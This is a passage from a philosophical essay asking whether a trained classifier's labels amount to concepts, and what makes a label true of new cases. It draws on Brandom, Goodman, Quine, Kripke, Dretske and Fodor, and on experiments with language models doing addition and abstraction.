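Brandom argues that a learner who can pick out arbitrary logical combinations of features it already detects, such as "striped and not furry", has shown only "the mastery of compound labels". Some theories of concepts give this ability great weight. However complicated the conditions for applying a label become, they add nothing to its meaning as a description until something follows from applying the label. The output "dog" from a softmax classifier is in effect the compound label "more like a dog than like a cat or a horse".

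### Words as classifiers

Some computational linguists nevertheless treat a classifier as part of a word's meaning. Kennington and Schlangen (2025), in *Could the Road to Grounded, Neuro-symbolic AI be Paved with Words-as-Classifiers?*, review this approach, which they helped to found. It goes back to Staffan Larsson's 2013 work on a classifier that learned whether a point was on the left or the right of a screen. In Kennington and Schlangen's 2015 version, each word has its own classifier. When someone refers to an object as "the red box", the object's visual features become a positive example for "red", for "box" and even for "the". Negative examples for a word can come from objects that speakers did not use the word to refer to. The trained classifier takes the features of a new object and returns a probability that the word fits.

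In this approach, the objects a word applies to are its extension, and the classifier is its intension, which is roughly whatever determines what the word applies to. The classifier can take the place of a predicate in formal logic. A logician can work out what follows from "red(x)", but the notation lacks the classifier's way of telling which things are red.

The approach is most convincing as a reply to the view that inferences are enough for having a concept. Kennington and Schlangen point out that a representation of "red" that a language model learns from text alone contains nothing about how red things look, so it can't be used to recognise them, which Brandom's parrot can at least do. The method also needs little data. One robot often learned a word from a single use of it and several camera frames of the object.

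The use of negative examples is less convincing. People tend to mention an object's colour only when it helps the listener, so a red ball that everyone calls "the ball" could end up as a negative example for "red". The classifier would then learn when speakers choose to say "red" as well as which things are red.

Kennington and Schlangen acknowledge a weakness in how their basic method combines words. To find the object that best fits a phrase, it multiplies the probabilities for each word, so an object that scores 0.9 for "red" and 0.8 for "box" scores 0.72 for "red box". But the best candidate for "toy gun" need not score highly for "gun". Separate classifiers also have the opposite fault to softmax, because a high score for one word doesn't lower the score for any other. The same patch could score 0.9 for both "red" and "green".

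### Adding a taxonomy

A combination of the two sides should therefore let labels exclude each other exactly when their meanings do. Noble, Larsson and Cooper (2022) propose a combination in *Classification systems*. They start from Marconi's distinction between referential and inferential competence, and build a single system in which classifiers provide the first and a taxonomy provides the second.

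The taxonomy consists of what Noble and colleagues call distinctions. One distinction divides animals into mammals, birds and so on, and another divides them by diet into herbivores, omnivores and carnivores. An animal must belong to exactly one class within each distinction, so "mammal" excludes "bird" but not "herbivore". Anything in one of these classes must also be an animal.

Engineers train a separate classifier for each distinction, using only examples from the broader class. The classifier that separates mammals from birds, for example, is trained only on animals, and it outputs the probability that something is a mammal given that it is an animal. The system multiplies these probabilities on the way down the taxonomy. If a picture has a 0.9 probability of showing an animal, and a 0.8 probability of showing a mammal given that it shows an animal, then "mammal" gets a probability of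 0.72. Because no probability is greater than 1, multiplying can't make "mammal" more probable than "animal".

Noble and colleagues compared this method with two others. The simpler one uses a single classifier that scores each label independently and ignores the taxonomy, so it can rate "mammal" as more probable than "animal". The other trains a classifier on only the most specific labels and adds up their probabilities to score the broader ones. They tested all three methods on artificial images of shapes with different colours and sizes, using 5 training images and 100 test images for each of the most specific labels. One of their measures was F1, which combines how often a system is right when it applies a label with what share of the label's instances it finds. The new method scored 0.90, the method that adds up probabilities scored 0.82, and the one that ignores the taxonomy scored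 0.81.

The result shows that a taxonomy can help a system name things when it has seen few examples. The advantage was smaller with more training data, and the images were very simple. More importantly for Brandom's argument, the test covered only naming and never required a system to draw a conclusion from a label. The experimenters chose each system's labels from the top of the taxonomy down, staying within the branch already chosen, so even the method that ignored the taxonomy always ended up with consistent labels.

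The system doesn't infer "animal" from "mammal" under either method. In the method that adds up probabilities, "animal" is a compound label that amounts to "dog or cat or horse" and so on through the list. A system that prints "animal" next to "dog" has done no more than a parrot that has learned to squawk "That's red, that's coloured". The new method doesn't reason from "mammal" to "animal" either, since it has to compute "animal" before "mammal".

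But the taxonomy can also be used without a picture. Noble and colleagues prove that, in their system, given that something is a mammal, the probability that it is an animal is 1. If the zookeeper reports that there is a mammal in the crate, a program with access to the taxonomy can conclude that there is an animal in it, and that there isn't a bird. This is a move within language in Sellars's sense, and Brandom's complaint about compound labels does not apply to it. This does not show that the program treats the conclusion as a commitment, which Brandom also requires. The engineers, not the training examples, supplied the taxonomy that makes the move possible.

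The system can still make very few kinds of inference. Noble and colleagues acknowledge that its taxonomy covers only inclusion and exclusion, so it cannot represent the fact that champagne comes from the Champagne region. They also leave open how to reason about things that nobody has observed. The system can estimate whether a particular object belongs to two classes by running both classifiers on it. To estimate how likely an unseen object of one class is to belong to another, it would need to combine the classifiers themselves, which Noble and colleagues describe as difficult.

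### Which inferences make a concept?

If having a concept requires making certain inferences, there ought to be a way to decide which ones. In *Brandom's Burdens*, a review of Brandom's book *Articulating Reasons*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore argue that he has no way to do this. Many philosophers would include only inferences that are good because of what the words mean, such as the one from "dog" to "animal". Brandom can't use that criterion because he wants to explain meaning by inference, so his explanation would be circular.

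Brandom includes inferences that depend on facts about the world among those that matter to having a concept. One example is the inference from "Lightning is seen now" to "Thunder will be heard soon". Fodor and Lepore reply that thunder follows lightning because of the laws of meteorology, not because of any rule of language. Nobody knows all such facts, so if having a concept meant mastering every inference that depends on them, no person would have any concepts. Brandom says that a metallurgist understands the concept of tellurium better than he does, but Fodor and Lepore think it more natural to say that the metallurgist has the same concept and knows more about tellurium.

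This objection seems right that two people can share a concept without drawing all the same inferences. Two oncologists can disagree about whether malignant tumours of some kind will respond to a drug, and for this to be a real disagreement they must mean the same thing by "malignant". But the objection gives little reason to think that the parrot has the concept, because we can know that a concept requires some inferences without knowing how many.

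Fodor and Lepore also argue that inferential roles don't combine as meanings do. People can understand new sentences because they know the words and how the sentence combines them. Someone who knows that green potatoes can be poisonous, however, will infer "possibly poisonous" from "green potato" but not from "green" or "potato" alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who identifies meaning with inferential role, but less so for the weaker claim that having a concept requires some inferences, among other things. The words-as-classifiers approach also has trouble with combinations.

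Their deepest objection is that "truth is what good inferences preserve", so an account of good inference already depends on a relation between words and the world and can't replace it. A speaker can't commit to all and only the good inferences without knowing which ones those are, and neither an individual nor a society knows that. They also complain that Brandom more or less leaves out the ability to apply words to things. This is unfair to his 2008 essay, which counts reliable responses to visible things among the circumstances of application. But including those responses doesn't settle what makes the application of a word true.

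Gauker accepts that words have uses, but objects that Sellars never specified the steps that are supposed to define those uses. The inference from "dog" to "animal" doesn't distinguish dogs from cats. A rule that lets a speaker go from "friendly, furry animal that yelps and growls" to "dog" might also let them call some friendly foxes dogs. Rules for entry transitions, the steps from perceiving something to saying something about it, are no easier to state. It is hard to believe that a rule entitles a speaker to say "That is a dog" whenever they are looking at one in sunlight, because the dog may look like a sheep and the speaker may catch only a glimpse of it.

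A classifier partly answers this complaint. Nobody can write down the conditions for saying "dog" on sight, but a trained network follows some such conditions, including for dogs that look like sheep, and engineers can check how often it labels correctly. The classifier doesn't help with the other steps, and following some conditions doesn't make them the correct ones.

Gauker also objects that even a complete list of steps could leave a language useless. He imagines a language with sensible entry transitions for "That's a dog", "That's a horse" and "That's a pig", in which speakers may infer only "How very nice!" from any of them. The words have circumstances and consequences, as Dummett requires, but the difference between dogs and pigs never affects what anyone says next. Gauker concludes that the steps as a whole must help people cooperate, perhaps by reflecting the structure of reality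 in a way that suits human purposes.

Sellars anticipated part of this later in his 1954 paper, where a pragmatist objects that treating language as a game with counters overlooks how it helps people find their way around the world. He replied that it is a category mistake to explain a sentence's meaning by its role in solving problems, and that the rules of language already cover inferences about the world and talk about conduct. Gauker finds this reply unsatisfactory, and he has a point, since the speakers who say "How very nice!" also have rules. Their example shows that adding a consequence to a classifier's label isn't enough. If an engineer makes every diagnosis on a list trigger the message "Consult a doctor", each diagnosis has a consequence, but the message doesn't help anyone tell a tumour from a cyst.

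These critics disagree with Brandom about what a concept is, but none of them claims that reliable labelling is enough to have one. Fodor and Lepore say that having the concept *dog* means being able to think about dogs as such, and labelling every picture of a dog correctly doesn't establish that ability either. They say that most philosophers who explain concepts by abilities require both some inferring, such as from "dog" to "animal", and some applying, such as picking out dogs in good conditions. By that standard, a classifier's correct labelling of dogs meets at most one of the two requirements.

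## How many concepts fit the same labelled examples?

Suppose a classifier's label is true of some things and false of others, whether or not the classifier has a concept in Brandom's sense. Something must then determine which things the label is true of. We can see how much the training examples leave open by considering a case small enough to count every possibility.

### Sixteen concepts for one set of labels

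In a toy world, every object is either red or blue, round or square, and large or small, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. A learner trains on only the four kinds in which red objects are round and blue objects are square. The teacher labels the large and small red balls "yes" and the large and small blue cubes "no".

The label could mean "red", "round", "red and round" or "red or round". All four fit the examples, giving "yes" for red balls and "no" for blue cubes. They differ only on the kinds of object the learner never saw, which are large and small red cubes and large and small blue balls. Each of those four kinds could independently be a "yes" or a "no", so 2⁴ = 16 concepts fit the examples. One of the odder ones is "red and either round or large", which includes large red cubes but not small ones.

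Even a million more pictures of red balls and blue cubes would still leave 16 concepts that fit. One labelled large red cube would cut the number to 8, and reducing it to one would take a label for each of the four missing kinds. The learner can't go by the majority of the concepts either, because for any missing kind, 8 of the 16 include it and 8 exclude it.

If there are N kinds of input and training includes m of them, 2^(N−m) concepts fit. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 1.27 × 10³⁰, possible black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. After a million different labelled pictures, the number of concepts that still fit has about 3.8 × 10²⁹ digits.

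### What a generalisation bound guarantees

Engineers nevertheless have good reason to expect a classifier with a good training score to do well on new pictures from the same source. A standard theorem of learning theory shows why. Let H be the set of concepts that the learner may choose from, fixed before it gets any data, and let n be the number of training examples, drawn independently from one source. The true error of a concept is the share of inputs from that source that it gets wrong. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every concept in H satisfies:

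true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality. For any one concept, the chance that its error on n examples is more than ε below its true error is at most e^(−2nε²). The chance that this happens for at least one concept in H is at most |H| times that bound. Setting |H|e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root above.

Suppose the learner chooses from only the 16 concepts and has 1,000 training examples, and we want 95% confidence, so δ is 0.05. The added term is then √((2.77 + 3.00) / 2000), or about 0.054. All 16 concepts fit the training examples without error, so we can be 95% confident that whichever one the learner picks will be wrong on at most about 5.4% of new inputs from the same source.

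But the theorem gives the same guarantee for all 16 concepts, so it gives no reason to prefer one. If the source yields only red balls and blue cubes, each concept has a true error of zero. Suppose the teacher meant "red" and the learner now meets all eight kinds of object equally often. A learner that picked "round" will misclassify every red cube and every blue ball, which make up half of the objects. One that picked "red and round" will misclassify only the red cubes, a quarter of the objects. These errors don't contradict the theorem, because its guarantee covers only objects drawn from the original source.

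The examples provide some information about the missing kinds. If red cubes and blue balls together made up more than 0.3% of the source, 1,000 examples would have had about a 95% chance of including at least one. So the learner can conclude that such objects are rare in the source, but it can't tell what to call them.

### Grue, gavagai and quus

Three famous philosophical puzzles resemble the 16 concepts, and people often run them together. Each asks a different question.

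The American philosopher Nelson Goodman asked which generalisations the evidence supports. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains, he defined a thing as "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. The evidence seems to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Yet the two generalisations conflict over any emerald first examined after t, which will be blue if it is grue.

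The puzzle is why green emeralds confirm the claim that all emeralds are green but not the claim that all emeralds are grue, even though everyone knows what both words mean. The same contrast appears in less contrived cases. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men there are.

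Goodman argued that whether the definition of a word like "green" or "grue" mentions a time depends on which words we start with. This was his reply to the objection that "grue" is defined using a time, while "green" is simply a colour. He introduced "bleen", which swaps green and blue in the definition of "grue". People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "examined before t and grue, or not so examined and bleen", so their definition of "green" would mention a time.

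Goodman's solution was that "green" is better entrenched, because people have used it in many more past predictions. This test would eliminate most of the 16 concepts. But "red" and "round" are both well entrenched. When two conflicting hypotheses have equal support and neither is better entrenched, Goodman's rules don't endorse either.

Quine asked what a word refers to. In his example, a linguist who hears "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past could translate it as "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Whenever one of these is present, so are the others. According to *Gavagai again* (Williams 2008), Quine claimed that an interpreter can choose any of them without much effect on which sentences come out true.

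One labelled red cube would help to separate "red" from "round", but no further example of when to say "gavagai" could separate a rabbit from its undetached parts. If a teacher labelled every possible picture, N − m would be zero and only one concept in the counting sense would remain, but Quine's question would be as open as before. He accepted that a practical linguist will choose "rabbit", but denied that this choice has any objective basis. A passage quoted in *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains the choice by the implicit maxim that a short expression probably refers to an enduring, fairly uniform object that moves as a whole against a contrasting background.

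*Rule-Following and Intentionality* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) sets out Kripke's argument about what makes any way of continuing from past examples correct. Suppose someone who has only added numbers below 57 works out 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus", where x quus y is x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. Every sum they had done before fits both functions, so perhaps 5 is the correct answer given what they meant.

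On the usual reading, the sceptic claims that no fact about the person's mind or behaviour makes 125 the correct answer, even if the person has a perfect memory and access to all those facts. The problem is therefore not a lack of evidence. Kripke went through a long list of candidate facts, including mental images, special feelings and the greater simplicity of addition. Recalling a general rule doesn't help, because the sceptic can reinterpret the words of the rule too. Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything "insane and intolerable", and looked for a way to grant the argument without accepting that conclusion.

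A trained network makes it easier to tell Goodman's question from Kripke's. After training, the weights determine what the network will output for a large red cube, and an engineer can run it to find out. But running it won't show whether an output of "no" is a mistake. It is a mistake if the label means "red", but not if it means "red and round".

### Addition beyond the trained lengths

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They treat the training data as the model's finite history of use. They conclude that neither a good held-out score nor success on any finite set of out-of-distribution tests shows that a model has acquired a rule. Their first experiments use addition, because its rule is the same however long the numbers are.

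In each main experiment, the researchers trained a small or medium-sized language model on 50,000 sums, with a limit on how many digits each number could have. They then tested it on sums with numbers within that limit, one or two digits over it, and three or four digits over it. An answer counted as correct only if every digit was right. In the table below, "Plain" means the model handled numbers as ordinary text.

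| Model | Longest trained number | Method | Trained lengths | 1–2 digits longer | 3–4 digits longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Plain | 94.44% | 0.10% | 0.00% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15 digits | Number features | 97.69% | 26.65% | 0.10% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Plain | 76.12% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Number features | 98.50% | 73.40% | 10.35% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 20 digits | Column positions | 91.80% | 72.85% | 34.20% |
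| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Plain | 98.60% | 13.60% | 2.29% |
| Lucie-7B | 30 digits | Number features | 99.11% | 33.55% | 8.18% |

The "number features" method adds an encoding of each number's value to the text and trains the model's internal states to represent things like digit columns and carrying. The "column positions" method marks which digits line up, but doesn't indicate how to add or carry them. Both methods improved accuracy on longer numbers, but accuracy still fell steeply.

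Barman and colleagues tested whether the models failed because they lacked the information they needed. They used a simple linear readout to try to recover the last digit of the answer from Llama-3.2-1B's internal state. This worked 12.7% of the time after plain training, where guessing would give 10%, and 84.8% of the time after training with number features. But the model trained with number features still failed on longer numbers. Barman and colleagues caution that longer numbers test both whether a model can represent long numerals and whether it can add them, and that the readouts do not fully separate the two.

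They also say the plus/quus problem predicts the collapse, which goes too far. Kripke's argument applies equally to a person who answers 125 and adds correctly for the rest of their life. It gives a reason to doubt that past use makes any continuation correct, but no reason to expect learners to fail. The table gives a more ordinary explanation of how each model performed. Two versions of Qwen3-0.6B trained to add numbers of the same lengths, and marking the columns raised accuracy on the longest numbers from 0% to 34.2%. The researchers credit most of the improvement to the bias the marks introduced.

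### Abstraction and recursion

Barman and colleagues think two abilities let a learner go beyond its examples. Abstraction replaces particular values with variables, which turns a worked case into a function. Recursion applies a procedure to its own output as often as necessary. They tested openly available models with up to 70 billion parameters for both abilities.

One abstraction test used 190 word problems that need only addition or subtraction. Models attempted each problem both with numbers and with letters in their place, which made the answer a formula. Without worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3-8B got 90.0% right with numbers and 64.7% with letters, and Llama-3.1-8B got 87.9% and 56.8%. The scoring may explain part of the gap, because it marked a formula wrong unless it matched the expected one exactly, even if the two were algebraically equivalent. When the prompt included five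 worked examples, some of the smallest models did better with letters than with numbers.

Another test used 214 pairs of school maths problems. In the first problem of one pair, Janet gets 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. Given the letters a, b, c and d for these quantities, a model should produce the formula (a − b − c)d. It then has to apply its own formula to the second problem, in which a laboratory makes 347 ceramic blanks, uses 89 and 53 of them and sells the rest for $17 each. The correct answer is $3,485. Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-8B did almost equally well when they solved the second problems directly, getting 91.6% and 90.2% right. When they used their own formulas, they got 86.9% and 72.0% right.

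The researchers then made the quantities much larger, so that the largest in each problem had 13 digits. Qwen3-32B's score with its formulas fell to 43.5%. Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 59.3% to 2.3%, even though it still found the right formula for more than 85% of the original problems. The trouble seems to have been mostly arithmetic. When Qwen3-32B received the same values for the letters but solved the problems directly, it scored 45.3%, hardly better than with its formulas.

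In the remaining tests, the prompt included the rule. For 500 yes-or-no geometry questions, the models were given a criterion, such as one for whether three points lie on a line, and had to show their working. The correct answer was "yes" for half the questions. OLMo-2-32B answered 57.4% of the questions correctly, but only 17.6% both correctly and with sound working. For Llama-3.1-70B, these figures were 80.0% and 69.0%. Qwen3-32B answered 62.0% correctly, and nearly all of those answers had sound working.

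For recursion, the prompt described how to add two numbers column by column and told the model to record every step. Qwen3-32B's correct sums fell from 90% for five-digit numbers to 39% for 35-digit numbers, and Llama-3.1-70B's fell from 82% to 0%. The recorded steps often had little to do with the answer. For 55,900 + 40,560, Qwen3-32B recorded steps that lead to 100,000, then gave the correct sum, 96,460. Most of its correct five-digit sums came without a correct record of the rule. The main text reports 24 correct executions of the rule among the 90 correct sums, while the appendix suggests that even lenient scoring finds none.

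These tests give good reason to think that a right answer is weak evidence that a model applied a particular rule. We learn less from them about which rule, if any, a model has. The researchers switched off Qwen3's "thinking" mode, in which it works at length before answering. Most people would also get multiplication problems with 13-digit numbers wrong if they had little room for working, and nobody concludes from this that they use "times" to mean something other than multiplication. A perfect score wouldn't answer Kripke's sceptic either, since a model that succeeds up to 35 digits could still be computing a quus-like function that differs from addition at 36.

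### Replies about prediction

Real learners favour some of the concepts that fit their examples over others. In *Natural Kinds*, Quine (1969) connected the grue puzzle to people's "innate flair" for natural kinds. The encyclopedia article *Natural kind* quotes his example of an animal rewarded for responding to a red circle, which will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. He argued that without such a "prior spacing of qualities", all stimuli would be equally alike and nobody could acquire a habit. In a passage reproduced in *Evolution Quotes* (2012), he attributed this sense of similarity to natural selection, insofar as it fits the regularities of nature. He added that science later develops more objective standards of similarity.

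The toy world shows how a standard of similarity can determine which concept a learner learns. Suppose a learner gives each new object the label of the training object most like it. A large red cube differs from a large red ball only in shape, and from a large blue cube only in colour. If all differences count equally, the red cube is equally close to both. If a difference in colour counts double, the red cube is closer to the red ball, so the learner labels it "yes". It labels blue balls "no" for the same reason, and has learned "red". If shape counts double instead, it learns "round" from the same examples.

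Machine-learning researchers use the term inductive bias for whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over others that fit the examples equally well. It can come from the design of the network, the encoding of its inputs or the training algorithm. Barman and colleagues ask where engineers are supposed to add the right biases. They note that transformers, the networks behind most language models, can in principle carry out any computation. This shows that someone could program a transformer to follow a rule, but not that it would learn the rule from examples. That seems right, but a bias only has to make the network generalise as we do in the cases that matter, even if it doesn't make the network good at learning rules in general.

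Some evidence suggests that networks and human languages favour some of the same meanings. If many Amsterdammers ride a heavy bike to work, then many ride a bike to work. "Few" supports the reverse inference: if few ride a bike to work, then few ride a heavy one. Linguists call "many" and "few" monotone because they support such inferences. "An even number of" supports neither inference, because including the light bikes can turn an even number of riders into an odd one. Jon Barwise and Robin Cooper proposed in 1981 that all such words made of a single unit of meaning, in every language, are either monotone or equivalent to monotone meanings joined by "and". *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* proposes that ease of learning may explain universals like this one, and investigates the idea using neural networks. It also discusses a different universal, conservativity, as a possible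 counterexample to this explanation.

A preference for monotone meanings can narrow the meanings that fit the examples to one. Suppose every display has six squares, and "Gleeb of the squares are red" is true when three or four are red and false when fewer are. The learner never sees a display with five or six red squares. Four meanings fit, and the only monotone one is "at least three". However, Barwise and Cooper's proposal also allows "at least three and at most four" and "at least three and at most five". It excludes only "three, four or six". We also can't infer from evidence about words like "many" whether a network's biases will suit a word like "malignant".

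The size principle, which Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum put forward in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference* (2007), lets a learner infer more from the same examples by considering how the teacher chose them. Suppose a teacher picks three examples at random from the things a new word applies to, and all three are Dalmatians. The word might mean "Dalmatian", which covers 100 animals in the area, or "dog", which covers 1,000. The chance of picking any particular Dalmatian is 1 in 100 if the word means "Dalmatian" and 1 in 1,000 if it means "dog". For three examples, the chances are 1 in a million and 1 in a billion, so the examples favour "Dalmatian" by 1,000 to 1. Even a learner who initially thought "dog" 50 times as likely should now favour "Dalmatian" by 20 to 1.

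The calculation assumes that the examples were drawn from the concept. Suppose instead that the teacher picks animals without regard to the word and tells the learner whether it applies to each one. Both hypotheses then predict "yes" for every Dalmatian, so three Dalmatians favour neither. Ordinary classifier training resembles this case, because the loss scores the label that a network gives to a picture, not how likely anyone was to choose that picture.

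Applying the size principle to a biased collection could also make the inference worse. Suppose that a tenth of all vixens have cubs with them, but photographers mostly notice those. Given three pictures of vixens with cubs, the principle would favour "vixen with cubs" over "vixen" by 1,000 to 1, even though the pictures all show cubs because of the photographers' habits.

Similarity, inductive bias and the size principle all help to explain which concept a learner will learn, and the size principle can also justify the choice when its assumption holds. This partly answers Goodman. But they do not explain what would make the learner's choice correct. A learner that chooses "round" because of its sense of similarity is mistaken only if something else has already settled that the label means "red".

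### Replies about correctness

If labelled examples don't fix what a concept means, a philosopher might hope that the learner's dispositions, meaning what it would do in cases that haven't come up, will fix it. On a simple version of this view, people mean addition by "plus" because they would answer any addition problem with the sum.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on rule-following describes two problems with the simple view that what people mean is fixed by how they are disposed to answer. Some numbers are too big for anyone to add, so people have no disposition to give their sum, and the sceptic can define a new version of quus that differs from addition only for those numbers. People also make systematic mistakes. If someone always forgets to carry and answers 28 to 19 + 19, the simple view implies that they mean a different function and have given the right answer. The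 same problem arises for networks. If a network's label means whatever the network would apply it to, then a classifier that outputs "vixen" only when there are cubs in the picture is never wrong.

The philosopher Simon Blackburn replied to the first problem that ordinary dispositions also cover situations that will never occur. A glass on Earth is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. The philosopher Paul Boghossian objected that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri and still be the same kind of object. But a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers, and what someone would do with such a brain is little evidence of their dispositions now.

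Barman and colleagues reply to the appeal to dispositions by asking how anyone could know that a model has a plus disposition and not a quus disposition, and what justifies the assumption that inputs beyond the training range will follow the same distribution. These are good questions about prediction, but they don't quite address Kripke's sceptic, who grants that we know every disposition. The problems of large numbers and of error are better objections because they remain even with that knowledge.

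Another reply appeals to learning in the limit, a branch of learning theory in which a learner may revise its guess after each example as long as it eventually settles on the right one. For example, a learner judging whether all the numbers in an endless sequence are positive can start by guessing that they are and change its guess if it reaches one that isn't. It will change its guess at most once, but while every number so far has been positive, it can't be sure that the rest will be. Barman and colleagues object that this reply assumes that "all" and "positive" keep the same meaning as the sequence gets longer, which is just what the sceptic disputes.

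This is a sound reply to anyone who uses learning in the limit against Kripke. The mathematics in the appendix is less reliable. One proposition implies that if a learner can settle every question of some type in the limit, then a computer could list all the cases where the answer is "yes" and all the cases where it is "no". A counterexample is the question of whether a given program will ever stop. A learner can answer "no" at first and switch to "yes" if the program stops, and so will always settle on the right answer, but no computer can list all the programs that run for ever. The objection about constant meanings doesn't depend on this proposition.

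The American philosopher David Lewis looked for the missing fact outside the speaker. He held that some properties are more natural than others because their instances really resemble one another, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate consistent with its use. On this view, green is more natural than grue. Quaddition is "worse by a disjunction" than addition, because someone who quadds does one thing with small numbers and another with large ones. Unlike Quine's sense of similarity, naturalness is supposed to help determine what words mean regardless of what a particular learner finds similar.

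If Lewis is right, a label can be true of things that don't closely resemble any of its training examples. But Boghossian doubted that a single notion of naturalness could cover both properties such as green and functions such as addition. Others object that Lewis's view makes it hard to explain how speakers normally know what they mean without working out which candidate is most natural. In the toy world, naturalness would rule out "red and either round or large", but being red isn't obviously more natural than being round.

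Kripke's answer, as Barman and colleagues present it, is that a continuation is correct if it survives a community's practice of correction. They argue that a person is continually subject to this practice, whereas a model under test is only compared with a benchmark, which is a fixed record of past judgements. The contrast is a little overdrawn, since engineers relabel data and retrain models that make mistakes. But if correctness does depend on such a practice, the training examples alone don't have to determine whether a red cube is a "yes". The people who use and correct the label would decide, perhaps only when someone brings them a red cube. Other philosophers would look instead at what causes a system to produce the label, or at what the label is for.

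## What could make a trained label true or false of a new case?

Suppose engineers train a classifier to output "cow" or "no cow". Every cow in the training pictures stands on grass, and the pictures without cows contain no grass. The classifier labels every held-out picture correctly. But it outputs "no cow" for a photograph of a cow on a beach and "cow" for a photograph of an empty meadow. Further tests show that it responds only to grass.

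Most people would say that the classifier has made two mistakes, but it may have learned to use "cow" for grass, in which case both answers are correct. The training pictures fit either interpretation, so something else has to determine which is right.

The simplest proposal is that a symbol is true of whatever causes it. Fodor calls this the crude causal theory, and *Covariance II* describes two problems with it. Some things that aren't cats cause the symbol for cats, and some cats don't cause it. Likewise, the meadow causes the classifier to output "cow", and the cow on the beach doesn't. But if "cow" means whatever causes it, then it means grass, and neither answer is a mistake. The simple view about dispositions had the same problem. If a scratch on the lens also caused the output, "cow" would mean "grass or a scratched lens".

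A causal theory that allows for error must therefore treat some causes as fixing the meaning and others as producing mistakes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, causal theories differ mainly in how they separate the two.

### Dretske's learning period

The American philosopher Fred Dretske proposed in 1981 that the causes at work during learning fix the meaning. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, starts from a definition of information. A signal r carries the information that s is F when:

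P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

Here k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain. Dretske argued against a lower threshold. If a probability of 0.9 were enough, a signal that gave two independent claims a probability of 0.91 each would carry the information that each is true. It would not carry the information that both are true, because the probability of that is only about 0.83.

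Dretske used learning to explain how beliefs can be false even though information, in this sense, can't be. A teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects the child's mistakes, until a state in the child's head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. From then on, that state represents things as birds. If an aeroplane later triggers it and the child says "bird", the child has a false belief.

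This account is the closest philosophical model of training followed by deployment. It seems to imply that "cow" is true of cows because engineers developed the label using pictures of cows, and that the classifier is wrong about the meadow.

However, Dretske's own test for which concept a learner has acquired suggests otherwise. He asked why a child who learns "water" hasn't learned "contains oxygen" instead, since every sample of water contains oxygen. He answered that we can test the child with air or rust. If the child doesn't call them water, the child isn't responding to oxygen, and the concept depends on the properties that cause the response. The empty meadow is the same kind of test. The classifier calls it "cow", so by this criterion it has acquired the concept *grass* and both its answers are correct.

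Dretske's account of information gives the same result unless we take the photographers' habits for granted. He held that coincidences carry no information. If all the spheres in some place happen to be plastic, a signal that something is a sphere does not carry the information that it is plastic. Grass often appears without cows outside the training pictures, so the output "cow" doesn't guarantee that there is a cow. But Dretske measured information against stable background conditions, which he called channel conditions. If "grass appears only with cows" counted as one, the output would carry the information that there is a cow. He admitted that what we treat as stable is partly a pragmatic matter. Engineers make a similar choice when they decide which source of pictures a classifier's accuracy refers to.

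### The disjunction problem

In *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, Fodor (1984) argued that a learning period can't separate mistakes from correct uses. Suppose a trainee learns to produce a symbol in situations of type S, without error. After training, a situation of a different type, T, also triggers the symbol. Dretske wants to say that the symbol is false of T. But if T had come up during training, it would presumably have triggered the symbol then too. So training actually linked the symbol to "S or T", which makes the symbol true of T. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because an "or" statement is a disjunction.

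In our case, S is a cow on grass and T is an empty meadow. If someone had put an empty meadow into the data at the end of training, the network would have output "cow". Fodor's argument therefore implies that the label is true of empty meadows.

If a beach cow had appeared at the very end of training, the network would have output "no cow", so the argument gives no reason to include beach cows in the label's meaning. But if the data had contained many beach cows from the start, all labelled "cow", gradient descent would probably have produced different weights and a network that responded to something more like cows. That is a fact about what a better-trained network's label would mean, and it is not obvious why it should determine what this network's label means.

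*Semantics, Wisconsin Style* considers the reply, on Dretske's behalf, that the teacher would have corrected the trainee for producing the symbol in T, but not in S. In supervised learning, if the meadow had been in the training data, it would have had the label "no cow", and the next update would have made "cow" less probable for it.

Fodor rejected the reply for two reasons. It changes Dretske's theory, because the teacher's intentions, rather than the link between the symbol and the world, now fix the meaning. It also defeats Fodor's aim of explaining how a physical system can represent anything without assuming a teacher who already has intentions.

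This second reason matters much less for a classifier. Philosophers distinguish the derived meaning of a road sign, which depends on people's arrangements, from the underived meaning that thoughts are supposed to have. A classifier's label can be wrong even if its meaning is derived, just as a road sign can be wrong.

But if the teacher's intentions fix the meaning, one of two identical networks can be right about a picture while the other is wrong. Suppose a second team of engineers wants to find pasture. They use the same pictures, starting weights and training program, but write "pasture" wherever the first team wrote "cow". The spelling of a label doesn't affect training, so the two networks end up with identical weights. The first team would have corrected its network's answer for the empty meadow, and the second team would have approved. So the first network is wrong about the meadow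 and the second is right. Anyone who wants the meaning to depend only on the network and its pictures must judge both networks' answers the same way.

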